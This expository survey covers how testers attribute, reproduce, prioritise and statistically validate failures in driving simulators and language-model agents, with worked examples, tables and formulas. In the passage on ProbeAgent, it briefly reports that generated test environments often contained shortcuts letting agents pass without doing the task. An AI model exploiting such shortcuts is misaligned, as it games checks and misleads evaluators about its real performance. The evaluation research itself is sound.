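The carmaker Renault faces this problem when its engineers update the simulator itself. One of its vehicle simulations joins more than ten modules, such as the battery, motor and air conditioning, and can take more than ten hours to compute half an hour of driving. If new module versions change the predicted driving range, engineers need to know which ones are responsible. Jiang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *ADIOSS*, explain that swapping one module at a time takes only one run per module, plus a reference run, but does not show how the changes interact. A small change may have a large effect only because another module hasn't changed to compensate. Testing every combination of old and new versions of ten modules,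 at ten hours per run, would take over a year.

They solve this by switching module versions during a single run. They tried it on a four-module model of an electric car, after raising the battery's internal resistance and the motor's maximum torque by 10 percent each. During a simulated drive of about ten minutes, the program cycled through all 16 combinations of old and new modules, spending two seconds on each. The program then searched for the pair of modules that best explained the differences from a reference run.

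The basic version chose the motor and the driveline, but the driveline had not changed. This wrong pair scored 8,467 and the right pair 8,471 (lower is better). After the researchers added a neural network to represent nonlinear behaviour, the method correctly chose the battery and motor, but only by a score of 45.2 to 45.5. A version that needs one additional simulation also chose the right pair. This was a single test with two known changes, and the margins were so small that an engineer should confirm the answer by swapping the suspected modules together. Two seconds may also be too short to reveal slow effects, such as a battery heating up.

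### Does the failure recur in other settings?

To check a repair, the team needs new scenarios that provoke the same mistake. A second collision isn't enough, because it could have a different cause.

In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how often new scenarios keep the mechanism of the original failure. They started with 30 failures of the driving software Autoware. They gave six language models a description of what had gone wrong, such as a vehicle blocking the car's path, and had them propose variations in the traffic, route and weather. Of 180 new scenarios, 94 produced a failure of some kind, but reviewers who studied the videos and logs confirmed the original mechanism in only 65. Another 34 were partial or borderline matches.

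Models that received only a summary of the scenario and a label such as "collision" kept the mechanism in 53 of 180 cases. The difference between 65 and 53 is not statistically significant. For nine of the 30 failures, none of the first scenarios kept the mechanism, and 132 further scenarios kept it for only three of those nine.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to language-model agents. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but stops without saving its report. A language model proposes an explanation, and another program builds sibling environments, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, data or file format. In one sibling, the agent might have to query a database and save the result. The same agent then runs in the siblings, and a language model judges whether the same error recurs.

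The researchers proposed 239 explanations and tested 119 of them within their budget.

| Result in the sibling environments | Label | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Error recurs in at least two-thirds | agent behaviour | 20 |
| Error recurs in fewer than two-thirds | weak | 26 |
| Error never recurs | task-specific | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | unverified | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings never recurred, so an explanation that fits one log often doesn't predict what the agent does elsewhere. Some of the labels may be wrong, though. A sibling counts if the error appears in any of the search's three attempts at that environment. If an agent makes a mistake in one run out of five, the error would appear in none of the nine attempts across three siblings 13 percent of the time, and the agent would meet the two-thirds rule only 48 percent of the time.

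Building valid environments was also difficult. Of 1,451 rounds of construction, including those for the initial tests, automatic checks rejected 349 and a reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the task. The researchers inspected 20 of the generated environments by hand and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. In the 16 agent set-ups with recorded usage, the agents read 365 million tokens, or pieces of text, over 936 runs.

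### Predicting a failure and causing it

A condition can predict failures without causing them. If heavy rain causes collisions and pedestrians run more often in it, running will correlate with collisions in random draws from the operating distribution, even if the pedestrian's speed makes no difference. A rule learned from those draws could include running as a warning sign. The team's slow-walk run avoids this error because it changes the speed while keeping the rain.

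Even a controlled change can leave the cause unclear if one simulator setting alters several conditions at once. "Heavy rain" might make the road slippery, blur the camera image and darken the sky. The reset run shows that the setting matters, but engineers still don't know whether to repair the brakes or the vision software. They could test a wet road in clear air, then a dry road with a blurred camera.

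Sibling environments have a similar limit because they all keep the suspected trigger. Huang and colleagues found that some agents keep researching and never create the required file when it must be in JSON format. If the failure recurred in more JSON tasks, that would show it is not confined to one task. To find out whether the format causes it, a tester would also need matching tasks that ask for a different kind of file.

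## How are severity, cost and information used to rank the next test?

The braking team now has more useful runs to make than its budget allows. It could look for new failures, study the collision further, or find out why the car sometimes brakes for reflections. To compare such different runs on a common scale, the team gives each candidate a utility score and runs the one with the highest score.

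### Building a utility score

The ranking starts with the chance that a run fails, which can come from a surrogate model or engineers' estimates, and the severity of that failure. For example, a team might assign 10 points to hitting a pedestrian, 4 to braking without reason in traffic and 1 to a needlessly hard stop. Multiplying the chance of failure by its severity gives the run's expected severity.

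This product still favours a known collision, because it is severe and almost certain to happen again, so the score also needs to account for novelty. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2022) studies searches for several kinds of rare item, such as promising drug molecules, and makes each further find of the same kind worth less. In its main example, m finds of one kind are worth log(m + 1) in total. With base-2 logarithms, the first find adds 1, the second 0.58 and the tenth 0.14. Cui and colleagues are stricter and count a repeated failure pattern only once when they measure diversity.

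Finally, the team divides by the cost of the run. With p for the chance of failure, s for severity, m for earlier finds of the same failure mode and c for minutes of simulation, the score is

p × s × [log₂(m + 2) − log₂(m + 1)] / c

| Candidate run | p | s | p × s | m | After novelty | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known collision in slightly heavier rain | 0.90 | 10 | 9.0 | 9 | 1.24 | 5 | 0.25 |
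| Bright reflections on an open road at night | 0.20 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Hard stop on a dry day | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Pedestrian who turns back midway at dusk | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.10 |

The known collision ranks first by a wide margin until the novelty step removes most of its lead. Dividing by cost then puts the reflection run first.

### The value of information

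This score rewards a run only for the failure it may reveal. An isolation run that passes would earn nothing, even if it told engineers exactly what to repair. The value of information measures a run by the expected improvement in a later decision:

value of a run = expected payoff of the best decision after seeing the result − expected payoff of the best decision now

*CrashGym* (2026), a study of language-model agents that experiment on simulated market crashes, states that "the value of an experiment is the decision it changes."

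Suppose the team makes the reflection run and the car stops abruptly in front of the car behind it, a failure with a harm of 4. The fault is equally likely to be in the camera software or the radar software, and the engineers have time to repair only one before the release. If they guess, they have a 50% chance of removing the harm, so they remove 2 units of harm on average. If one more run can separate the two causes, they will make the right repair and remove all 4, so that run is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

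The team could instead search for a new failure. If a search run has a 5 percent chance of finding a late-braking failure with a harm of 10 that the engineers can then repair, the run is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The team should therefore isolate the cause first. Once it knows the cause, another isolation run can't change the repair and is worth nothing, so the team should then search.

The same arithmetic shows when to switch to search runs if the evidence builds up gradually. When the likelier cause has probability q, a run that identifies the cause is worth 4 × (1 − q). This falls below 0.5, the value of a search run, once q exceeds 87.5 percent. If it took four runs to separate the causes, each would also be worth only 0.5 on average. And if the engineers had time to repair both programs, isolation would save them only the unnecessary repair.

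The 5 percent is the least well-supported number in the example. The team can use a Good–Turing estimate to gauge how often random runs will show something new, but most new outcomes may be harmless. Using the 5 percent also assumes that engineers can repair what they find. If a new failure had two equally likely causes and the team had no runs left to tell them apart, the search run would be worth only 0.25.

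Ranking tests by value can lead to a different choice from ranking them by entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Pfeiffer and colleagues use. An isolation test that separates two equally likely causes removes one bit of entropy, while a search run with a 5 percent chance of failure removes about 0.29 bits. Both rules favour isolation here. If the reflection failure had a harm of only 0.4, isolation would still remove one bit, but its value would fall to 0.2 and search would have the higher value.

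*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) compares the two rules on simulated devices that have jobs to run. One rule picks diagnostic tests for their value to the remaining jobs, and the other picks them for their expected information. The study also includes random testing and no testing for comparison. Every testing method ran 96 tests across 24 devices, so any difference in cost between them came from which tests they picked. The study reports evidence that selecting tests has an effect beyond that of running the same number at random. Under one set of starting beliefs, the information rule disproved 30 suspected conditions and the value rule disproved 29, so counting disproved conditions would hardly distinguish the two.

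The study also compares its results with those of a controller that knows every hidden condition for free. In one experiment, jobs cost about 9,030 units without tests, 8,323 with cheap tests and 7,543 with perfect knowledge. The tests therefore achieved 48 percent of the maximum possible saving from information. The braking team can calculate a similar limit. Perfect knowledge of the reflection fault's cause is worth 2, so all the isolation runs on that fault together can't be worth more than 2.

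### Fifty trials of an airline agent

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested severity-weighted selection on a language-model agent that books, changes and cancels flights. The agent may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so a tester must decide which of 70 scenarios to run and which to repeat.

They give each scenario an impact score before testing starts:

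- 5 if the task calls for an irreversible action;
- 4 if it changes a booking and needs payment or confirmation;
- 3 if it changes a booking without either;
- 1 if the agent only looks something up.

Each failed trial adds its scenario's impact score to a total, and the aim is to make that total as high as possible with a fixed number of trials.

Their method uses Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. For each scenario, the program keeps a probability distribution over possible failure rates. Before every trial, it draws one rate at random from each distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. Draws for a scenario with many trials stay close to the observed rate because its distribution is narrow, while a scenario with few trials has a wide distribution and sometimes gets a high draw, which can lead the program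 to run it and learn more about its failure rate.

The distribution after f failures and g passes is Beta(1 + f, 1 + g), with an average of (1 + f)/(2 + f + g). Suppose a scenario with impact 5 has failed once in four trials. Its average failure rate is 2/6, so the average product of its impact and failure rate is 1.67. An untried scenario with impact 3 has an average failure rate of 1/2 and an average product of 1.5. If these were the only two scenarios, the untried one would get the next trial about 46 percent of the time. If the untried scenario then passed ten trials, its average product would fall to 0.25, and the program would seldom pick it.

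A second version also learns from features of the task, such as whether it involves payment. It uses the trials so far to predict a failure rate for every scenario, and counts each prediction as two extra trials of that scenario. A predicted rate of 70 percent adds 1.4 failures and 0.6 passes, even if nobody has run that scenario yet.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recorded 824 trials in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both the agent and the customer. They then had each selection method draw its trials from these recordings, and repeated this 30 times with the recordings shuffled. They compared the totals with those of an oracle given every recorded outcome in advance.

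| Selection method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Severity × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling without features | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

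At 50 trials, Thompson sampling with features found 3.5 times as much impact-weighted failure as uniform allocation. A simple rule, which multiplies severity by the observed failure rate and picks a random scenario one time in ten, came within four percentage points of Thompson sampling, measured as a share of the oracle's total. The two methods did not differ significantly at 100, 150 or 200 trials. Thompson sampling did better at 300 and 500, where it explored less as its evidence grew while the simple rule kept exploring at the same rate. A team with a small budget could use the simple rule and lose little.

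The reported costs let us separate the effect of severity from the effect of finding more failures. They imply that in 50 trials, uniform allocation found about 22 failures with an average impact of 2.9. The rule based on failure rate alone found about 42 with an average impact of 4.0, and Thompson sampling with features found about 44 with an average impact of 4.9. Weighting by severity therefore barely changed the number of failures found, but almost all of them were now in tasks with irreversible actions.

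Uniform allocation used 34 percent of its 50 trials on scenarios that never failed in any recording, compared with 2.8 percent for Thompson sampling with features. Thompson sampling with features also cost less, 6.7 cents rather than 9.8 cents, although none of the methods took cost into account. These costs are for the simulated customer only, not the agent.

The objective counts every repeat of a failure at full value. Five irreversible tasks that failed ten times each would score 250 (5 tasks × 10 failures × a weight of 5), the same as fifty different irreversible tasks that each failed once. The five tasks would score only about 86 under the logarithmic novelty rule. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more diverse ones.

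Failures were also common. The costs imply that GPT-4o failed about 42 percent of the trials, so every method soon had failures to learn from. Newer agents may fail much less often. If they failed each task once in 200 trials, most 50-trial budgets would contain no failures, and the program could rank scenarios only by their impact scores and the number of passes.

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which generates tests of whether conversational agents follow company policies, rewards the opposite outcome. Its program pairs a policy condition with an instruction for changing a test, such as "omit one required input". One experiment had 11,466 possible pairs and allowed at most 400 attempts. The program first picks the condition least like those it has already used. It then picks the instruction with the highest score, which is the product of three numbers: an optimistic estimate of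 the chance that the instruction will yield a test, an optimistic estimate of that test's reward, and a penalty that halves the score for each earlier use.

A test earns the full reward if the agent passes it. Lin and colleagues chose this rule because the agents they study follow policy most of the time, so a test the agent fails may well be faulty. This reward may steer the program away from instructions that expose real faults, but the altered tests still accounted for 10 of the 12 runs in which an expert confirmed a fault.

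For the airline domain, the program needed an average of 52 attempts to write 50 tests, compared with 75 for uniform selection and 53 for Thompson sampling. Most of the other learning methods also produced tests of similar quality, although only large differences would have been visible with three runs per method. Learning during the run saved few attempts here. A version that never updated its starting estimates needed about 55, while Exp3, a rule that learns from results, needed 68.

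### Ordering tests after a software update

When engineers change a system they have already tested, they often already have a list of tests and need only decide which to run first. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, studied this for carmakers' wireless updates. Their 224 tests combine seven vehicles, 22 driving scenarios and two functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Running them all takes about 59 hours.

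The CRISP tool sorts the tests by the safety margins measured before the update, smallest first. A test that came within 5 metres of breaking the following-distance requirement would run before one that came within 30 metres. This ordering by "criticality" accounts for how close each test came to failure, but not for how much harm a failure would do.

To judge an ordering, researchers commonly use the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n tests, of which m fail at positions TF₁ to TF_m, it is

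APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TF_m)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

With ten tests and two failures, the score is 0.9 if the failures come first and second, and 0.1 if they come last. It is 0.5 whether they come first and tenth or fifth and sixth. A random order averages 0.5. The highest possible score for n tests with m failures is 1 − m/(2n), so a test suite with many failures can't get close to 1 even in a perfect order.

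Bombarda and colleagues made five updates that worsened the car's behaviour. They compared CRISP with random ordering and with AP-DISC, an earlier method that first runs the tests with the most abrupt jumps in the output signals.

| Update | Failing tests | Tests to first failure: CRISP | AP-DISC | Random | APFD: CRISP | AP-DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking force cut to 10% | 46 of 133 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
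| Shorter following distance, weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 9 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Steering cut to 10% | 33 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Shorter planning horizon | 25 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Road-curve signal cut to 10% | 7 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 13.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

CRISP had the best average APFD, at 0.74, compared with 0.69 for AP-DISC and 0.49 for random order. AP-DISC reached the first failure sooner on average, after 1.6 tests compared with 3.0 for CRISP. APFD is more useful when a team wants to find all the failures early, but if the team will stop and repair the software at the first failure, the method that finds that failure soonest is the better choice.

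The second update made the car follow at 10 metres instead of 20, and Bombarda and colleagues argue that such a disruptive change weakens the link between old margins and new failures. CRISP took nine tests to reach the first failure, while random ordering took 2.8. The random result was lucky, because with 23 failures among 133 tests, a random order should reach the first failure at about position 5.6, but CRISP was still slower than that. CRISP nevertheless had the highest APFD for this update because the other failures came soon after.

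CRISP can also skip tests. If the seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario before the update, it tests only the vehicle with the smallest margin. At the loosest setting, this saved 26 to 30 percent of the testing time for each update. It missed no failures for one update but missed 68 percent of them for another, which shortened the planning horizon and affected some vehicles differently from others.

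### The 2026 self-driving competitions

Two competitions in 2026 used APFD to compare tools that order tests for a simulated lane-keeping car. The organisers drew the tests from the same public collection of 32,580 roads that Ali and colleagues used to study removing repetitive tests. Each tool received one test suite with known results to learn from, then ordered other suites of 10 to 200 roads without running them.

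*ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) covers the competition with more entrants, including ITEP4SDC, the only entrant in the other competition.

| Tool | APFD | Simulated driving to first failure | Suites it managed to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 52 s | 100% |
| ITEP4SDC | 0.79 | 55 s | 14.3% |
| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 46 s | 14.5% |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 48 s | 100% |
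| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 78 s | 100% |
| Random order | 0.50 | 146 s | 100% |

The APFD figures cover only the suites that a tool managed to order. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, by Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, reports that ITEP4SDC succeeded on 5,941 suites and failed on 35,659. A team that used EagleSemble where it worked and random order elsewhere would get an average APFD of only about 0.54. RoadFury handled every suite, so it is the better choice in practice despite the small gap in the table.

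The organisers also scored the tools by simulation time instead of number of tests, because longer roads take longer to drive. RoadFury and EagleSemble both scored 0.83 on this measure. Scores from the published formula can exceed 1, so they aren't percentages. If a suite has one failing test and the tool puts it first, the score can approach 1.5. The scores are still useful for comparing tools on the same suites.

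Both measures count all failing tests equally, so twenty roads on which the car leaves its lane for the same reason count as twenty failures, and a slight drift counts as much as a dangerous one. The tools also fix the whole test order in advance, even though a team that finds ten similar failures in the first ten runs would do better to try a different kind of test. A novelty term in the utility score would encourage that.

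### Arbitrary weights

The first objection is that the severity numbers are invented. Nobody has measured whether hitting a pedestrian is 2.5 times as bad as stopping abruptly in traffic, yet the ranking depends on that ratio.

In *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues group requirements into levels of importance instead of giving each an exact number. For the Mazda driving software they used, the levels run from stability, the most important, through safety and traffic rules to comfort. An impossible steering angle therefore ranks above coming too close to another vehicle, though another company might reverse that order. The seven requirements give 128 combinations of violations, and the search targets the highest-ranked ones.

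Their tool, EMOOD, also ranks combinations by how likely they are to occur, which it judges from similar combinations that the search has already found or failed to find. It then adds the two ranks with equal weight. With 20,000 scenarios per search, EMOOD found an average of 30.7 combinations in an overtaking situation, 4.7 more than ranking by importance alone, and 28.8 in a right turn, 3.2 more. Including likelihood clearly helped, but these results don't show that equal weights are right.

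A sensitivity check can show whether the exact weights matter. In the braking team's table, the reflection run stays in first place as long as unnecessary braking is at least a quarter as bad as hitting a pedestrian. If everyone on the team agrees that it is, they don't need to settle on an exact number. The choice of isolation over search is even more secure, because it would reverse only if the undiscovered failure's harm were above 40 instead of 10. If reasonable weights put different tests first, the team can run both.

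### Hazards with low scores

A sensitivity check helps less when a hazard scores low because nobody understands it. In the airline experiment, a lookup task has an impact of 1, so its impact multiplied by its failure rate can never exceed 1. A task with an impact of 5 ranks above it whenever the program draws a failure rate above 20 percent for that task, even if the lookup fails every time. If some lookups revealed one customer's details to another, they would still have an impact of 1 because the score is fixed.

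Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong impact score could lead a program to neglect serious scenarios. They add that a scenario with few trials is unexamined and should not be called verified safe.

The usual remedy is a minimum number of runs for each hazard. With 240 runs left, the braking team could reserve 30 for each of its three hazards and allocate the other 150 by score. Thirty runs have a 96 percent chance of showing a failure that occurs in one run out of ten under the conditions tested, but only a 26 percent chance if it occurs in one out of a hundred. The reserve keeps any hazard from being grossly neglected, but the team gives up some high-scoring runs.

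### Short-sighted choices

Ranking only the next run can also use the budget badly. Pfeiffer and colleagues give an example with three tests that yield 3, 4 and 6 units of information and cost 3, 4 and 5. The third test has the best ratio of information to cost, but with a budget of 7, choosing it leaves too little for either of the others. The first two together cost 7 and yield 7 units instead of 6.

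Dividing value by cost works better for some aims than for others. Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs*, cite a guarantee that it achieves at least half the best possible total when the values of the choices add up. Strictly, the guarantee also requires comparing the result with the single most valuable run that fits the budget. Values roughly add up in this way for a team that wants a list of different failures.

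Ranking tests by expected improvement per unit of cost can work badly for a team that wants only the most severe failure, because only its best find counts. Astudillo and colleagues prove that this ratio rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. It may use the whole budget on low-cost runs that are each expected to bring a slight improvement, when one high-cost run could have found a far worse failure. Ignoring cost can be just as bad, since the tester may use up the budget on one high-cost run when many low-cost runs would have done better.

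Short-sighted planning can also rule out useful isolation runs. Suppose the engineers are 80 percent sure that the camera software caused the reflection failure, and each isolation run points to the right cause 75 percent of the time. If one run points to the radar, the camera is still the more likely cause, at 57 percent. The engineers would make the same repair whatever the result, so one run has no value. But if two runs both point to the radar, the radar becomes the more likely cause, at 69 percent, and the engineers change the repair. With a harm of 4, the pair is worth 0.25, but a team that evaluates one run at a time would never make the first run.

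Look-ahead methods evaluate such sequences. For each candidate, Nguyen and Garnett consider every possible result, then assume the tester spends the whole remaining budget at once on the best batch of runs. This is much quicker than examining every future sequence, and it accounts for the remaining budget. Their method beat the alternatives in their experiments, including one on drug discovery. They also prove that no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result in every case, because the only information about where to find a large group of valuable items might come from testing a few unremarkable ones.

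Planning more than one test ahead isn't always worth the extra computation. In simulations with 40 modules and 100 tests, Pfeiffer and colleagues found that planning two tests ahead instead of one made little difference to diagnostic certainty over roughly the first 25 tests. It also took about four times as much computing time. The added time matters little when each simulation takes several minutes, but it grows rapidly with each further test planned ahead.

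Looking ahead also relies more on the model. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) warns that looking ahead may do harm if the model is wrong. If the reflection failure came from a map error, a plan to test whether the camera or the radar was at fault would use up several runs and still lead to the wrong repair.

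## How many runs does a claim about failure rate need?

Suppose the engineers have fixed the faults that the braking team found, and the company wants to claim that the car fails in fewer than 1 percent of its encounters with pedestrians. Runs that the team picked for severity or novelty can't support this claim without a statistical correction. The simplest evidence is a new set of runs, drawn at random from the operating distribution, with the software kept unchanged during the test.

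### Counting clean runs

If the failure rate is p, n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence, the tester picks n so that a system exactly at the limit would get through without a failure at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

A limit of 1 percent needs 299 clean runs, so 300 are just enough. A limit of 1 in 1,000 needs 2,995. The number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the limit, because ln 0.05 is about −3. At five minutes a run, one simulator would finish 2,995 runs in a little over ten days, but a limit of one in a million would take it 28 years. A hundred simulators could finish those runs in under four months, since random runs don't depend on each other's results.

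Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95 percent means a clean result would have had at most a 5 percent chance if the failure rate were above the limit. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

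Good systems often fail this test too. A car with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, gets through 300 runs without a failure only 22 percent of the time. The team can allow one failure if it decides this before testing. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed from 2,995 to about 4,740, but a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000 then passes 75 percent of the time instead of 55 percent.

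Independence matters as much as the number of runs. If the team draws 30 situations and runs each one ten times in a deterministic simulator, its 300 clean runs count as only 30, and they support a limit of 9.5 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyzes the case where testers only suspect that their runs are related. In its autonomous-vehicle example, this doubt eventually undermines confidence in the limit as failure-free runs accumulate, probably because runs that tend to repeat the previous outcome could also produce a very long clean record.

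### The ISO 21448 distance

Road testers count kilometres instead of runs. ISO 21448 is an international standard for driving functions that can cause harm even when no component has broken, and one of its annexes gives a formula for how far to drive. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out its derivation for automatic emergency braking:

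1. The hazard is unintended braking, which can lead to a rear-end collision.
2. As a benchmark, the system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.
3. Dividing the yearly number of rear-end collisions by the total distance driven gives the accepted rate, A_H. Developers can make it stricter with a safety factor.
4. If unintended braking happens independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none over a distance τ is e^(−A_H·τ).
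5. Setting this chance equal to α, the accepted risk of passing a system at the limit, gives

τ = −ln(α) / A_H

In a hypothetical country where people drive 500 billion kilometres and have 500,000 rear-end collisions a year, A_H is one collision per million kilometres. The required test distance is 3.0 million kilometres at 95 percent confidence and 4.6 million at 99 percent. The standard sets no minimum confidence level, and its example uses 67 percent, which would require only 1.1 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues report that going from 67 to 99 percent multiplies the distance by 4.6, but the formula gives 4.2.

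The benchmark treats every needless braking as if it caused a collision. Developers can relax the benchmark by estimating how often needless braking would cause one. If another car is close behind in one case out of five, and its driver fails to react in one of ten such cases, only one needless braking in 50 leads to a collision. The system may then brake needlessly 50 times as often, and the test distance needed for 95 percent confidence falls from 3 million kilometres to 60,000. But this reduction depends on two estimated probabilities, and the usual calculation ignores their uncertainty.

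Betschinske and colleagues reviewed this and other ways to cut the driving.

| Method | Source of the saving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count a more frequent precursor, such as a false collision prediction | Frequent events give estimates sooner | The link from precursor to braking may differ between systems |
| Test redundant sensors separately | Each sensor can meet a looser limit | Sensors may fail together |
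| Drive demanding routes | More failures per kilometre | Nobody has shown how to correct for the choice of route |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Every drive adds information | The answer depends heavily on how testers measure nearness |
| Replay recorded drives | Old data can test new software | A change of sensors makes the recordings doubtful |
| Run scenarios in simulation or on a test track | Far less driving | No accepted conversion from scenarios to kilometres |

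They conclude that each method has missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They describe their ratings as subjective.

### Why repeated looks matter

The 5 percent risk applies to a single attempt of fixed length. If a system exactly at the limit gets three fresh attempts, it passes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. With ten attempts, the probability is 40 percent. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) observes that such a system will eventually pass, given enough attempts, even if nobody repairs it.

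Extending a failed test also raises the risk of wrongly passing a system. Suppose a team plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and continues to 4,740, the number required when one failure is allowed. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit can now pass with no failures in the first 2,995 runs or one failure in 4,740, so its total chance of passing is 7.6 percent. Under the ISO calculation, a tester who sees a failure therefore has to begin a new test.

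Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, avoids this problem by fixing a decision rule in advance instead of a number of runs. The tester chooses an unacceptable failure rate, say 1 in 1,000, and a rate that a good system should achieve, say 1 in 10,000. After every run, the tester divides the probability of the results so far under the good rate by their probability under the unacceptable one. A pass multiplies this ratio by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.1.

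The system passes when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and fails when the ratio drops to β/(1 − α), where β is the accepted risk of rejecting a good system. With α at 5 percent and β at 10 percent, these thresholds are 18 and 0.105. The system passes after 3,210 runs with no failures, or after 5,768 runs with one. It fails if one failure occurs in the first 57 runs, or two in the first 2,600 or so.

If no failures occur, the sequential test takes slightly more runs than the fixed test's 2,995, so Betschinske and colleagues see its main benefit as being able to continue after a failure. They also warn that both of the failure rates it compares must be no higher than the acceptable rate. One published proposal set the lower of the two at the acceptable limit and the other above it, which shortened the test but no longer ensured that it would reject systems slightly worse than acceptable.

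### The next test after a repair

Wald's test assumes that the system stays the same, but engineers usually repair a safety-critical system as soon as it fails. Littlewood and Wright met this problem with the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands with 99 percent confidence, which takes 4,603 demands in a row without a failure. The question was whether engineers should repeat the same test if the software failed and they repaired it.

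Repeating the test gives no credit for earlier successes, which looks cautious, but it also ignores an early failure. Littlewood and Wright instead start from a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, and update it with every result. Reaching 99 percent confidence then takes a total of 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one or 8,402 with two.

They prefer a second rule, based on the chance that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. After n clean demands, the uniform prior gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m will also be clean. For n = 4,602 and m = 1,000, this is 82 percent. If one demand fails, it takes 9,681 demands in total to reach the same 82 percent.

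| Demand on which the first test failed | Further clean demands for 99% confidence in the rate | Further clean demands for an 82% chance of 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,680 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,681 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,648 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 5,079 |

Under the first rule, a late failure makes the next test shorter than the original. Under the second, the next test is always longer, which Littlewood and Wright consider the right response to a failure.

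The first rule doesn't keep the false-pass risk at 1 percent, though. If the repairs changed nothing and the software stayed exactly at the limit, it would pass the first or second test 1.6 percent of the time. Statisticians disagree about whether this matters. The higher risk is acceptable to someone deciding what to believe about this particular system, but not to a regulator who wants to limit how often bad systems pass.

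The order of the runs also matters. Reactor testers ran demands in batches for convenience, one type of accident at a time, and a simulation team might group its runs by map. A team that does this must finish every batch before counting failures, because the first failure in grouped order may not be the first in random order.

### Bounds that hold at any time

Anytime-valid bounds let a tester check the evidence after every run and stop whenever it is strong enough. One way to build them is to treat the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is m. Each run multiplies the capital by

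1 + λ(m − Y)

where Y is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is m or higher, these bets don't make money on average, and a theorem by Jean Ville states that the capital then has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. Once it reaches 20, the tester can therefore reject a rate of m or more with 95 percent confidence, however often they looked.

| Bet λ, for a limit of 1% | Clean runs needed with no failures | Clean runs needed with one failure |
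|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (the maximum) | 299 | cannot pass |
| 0.9 | 335 | 582 |
| 0.5 | 601 | 738 |

The zero-failure test is the largest possible bet. It needs the fewest clean runs to support the claim but loses everything at the first failure. Smaller bets need more clean runs but don't lose everything when a run fails. The tester may also change the bet during the test, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

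Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use betting to decide when a controller trained in simulation may replace one that already works safely in the real environment. Their method, Dejavu, has five steps:

1. Train a candidate controller in the simulator, then freeze it.
2. Record the current controller at work in the real environment.
3. Reweight each recording by how likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions. This estimates the candidate's safety cost before it has ever acted.
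4. Use betting to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's average cost, and update it as recordings arrive.
5. Deploy the candidate once the bound is no higher than the safety limit, or refuse it if the data budget runs out first.

A poor simulator makes candidates harder to certify, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because all the certifying data come from the real environment.

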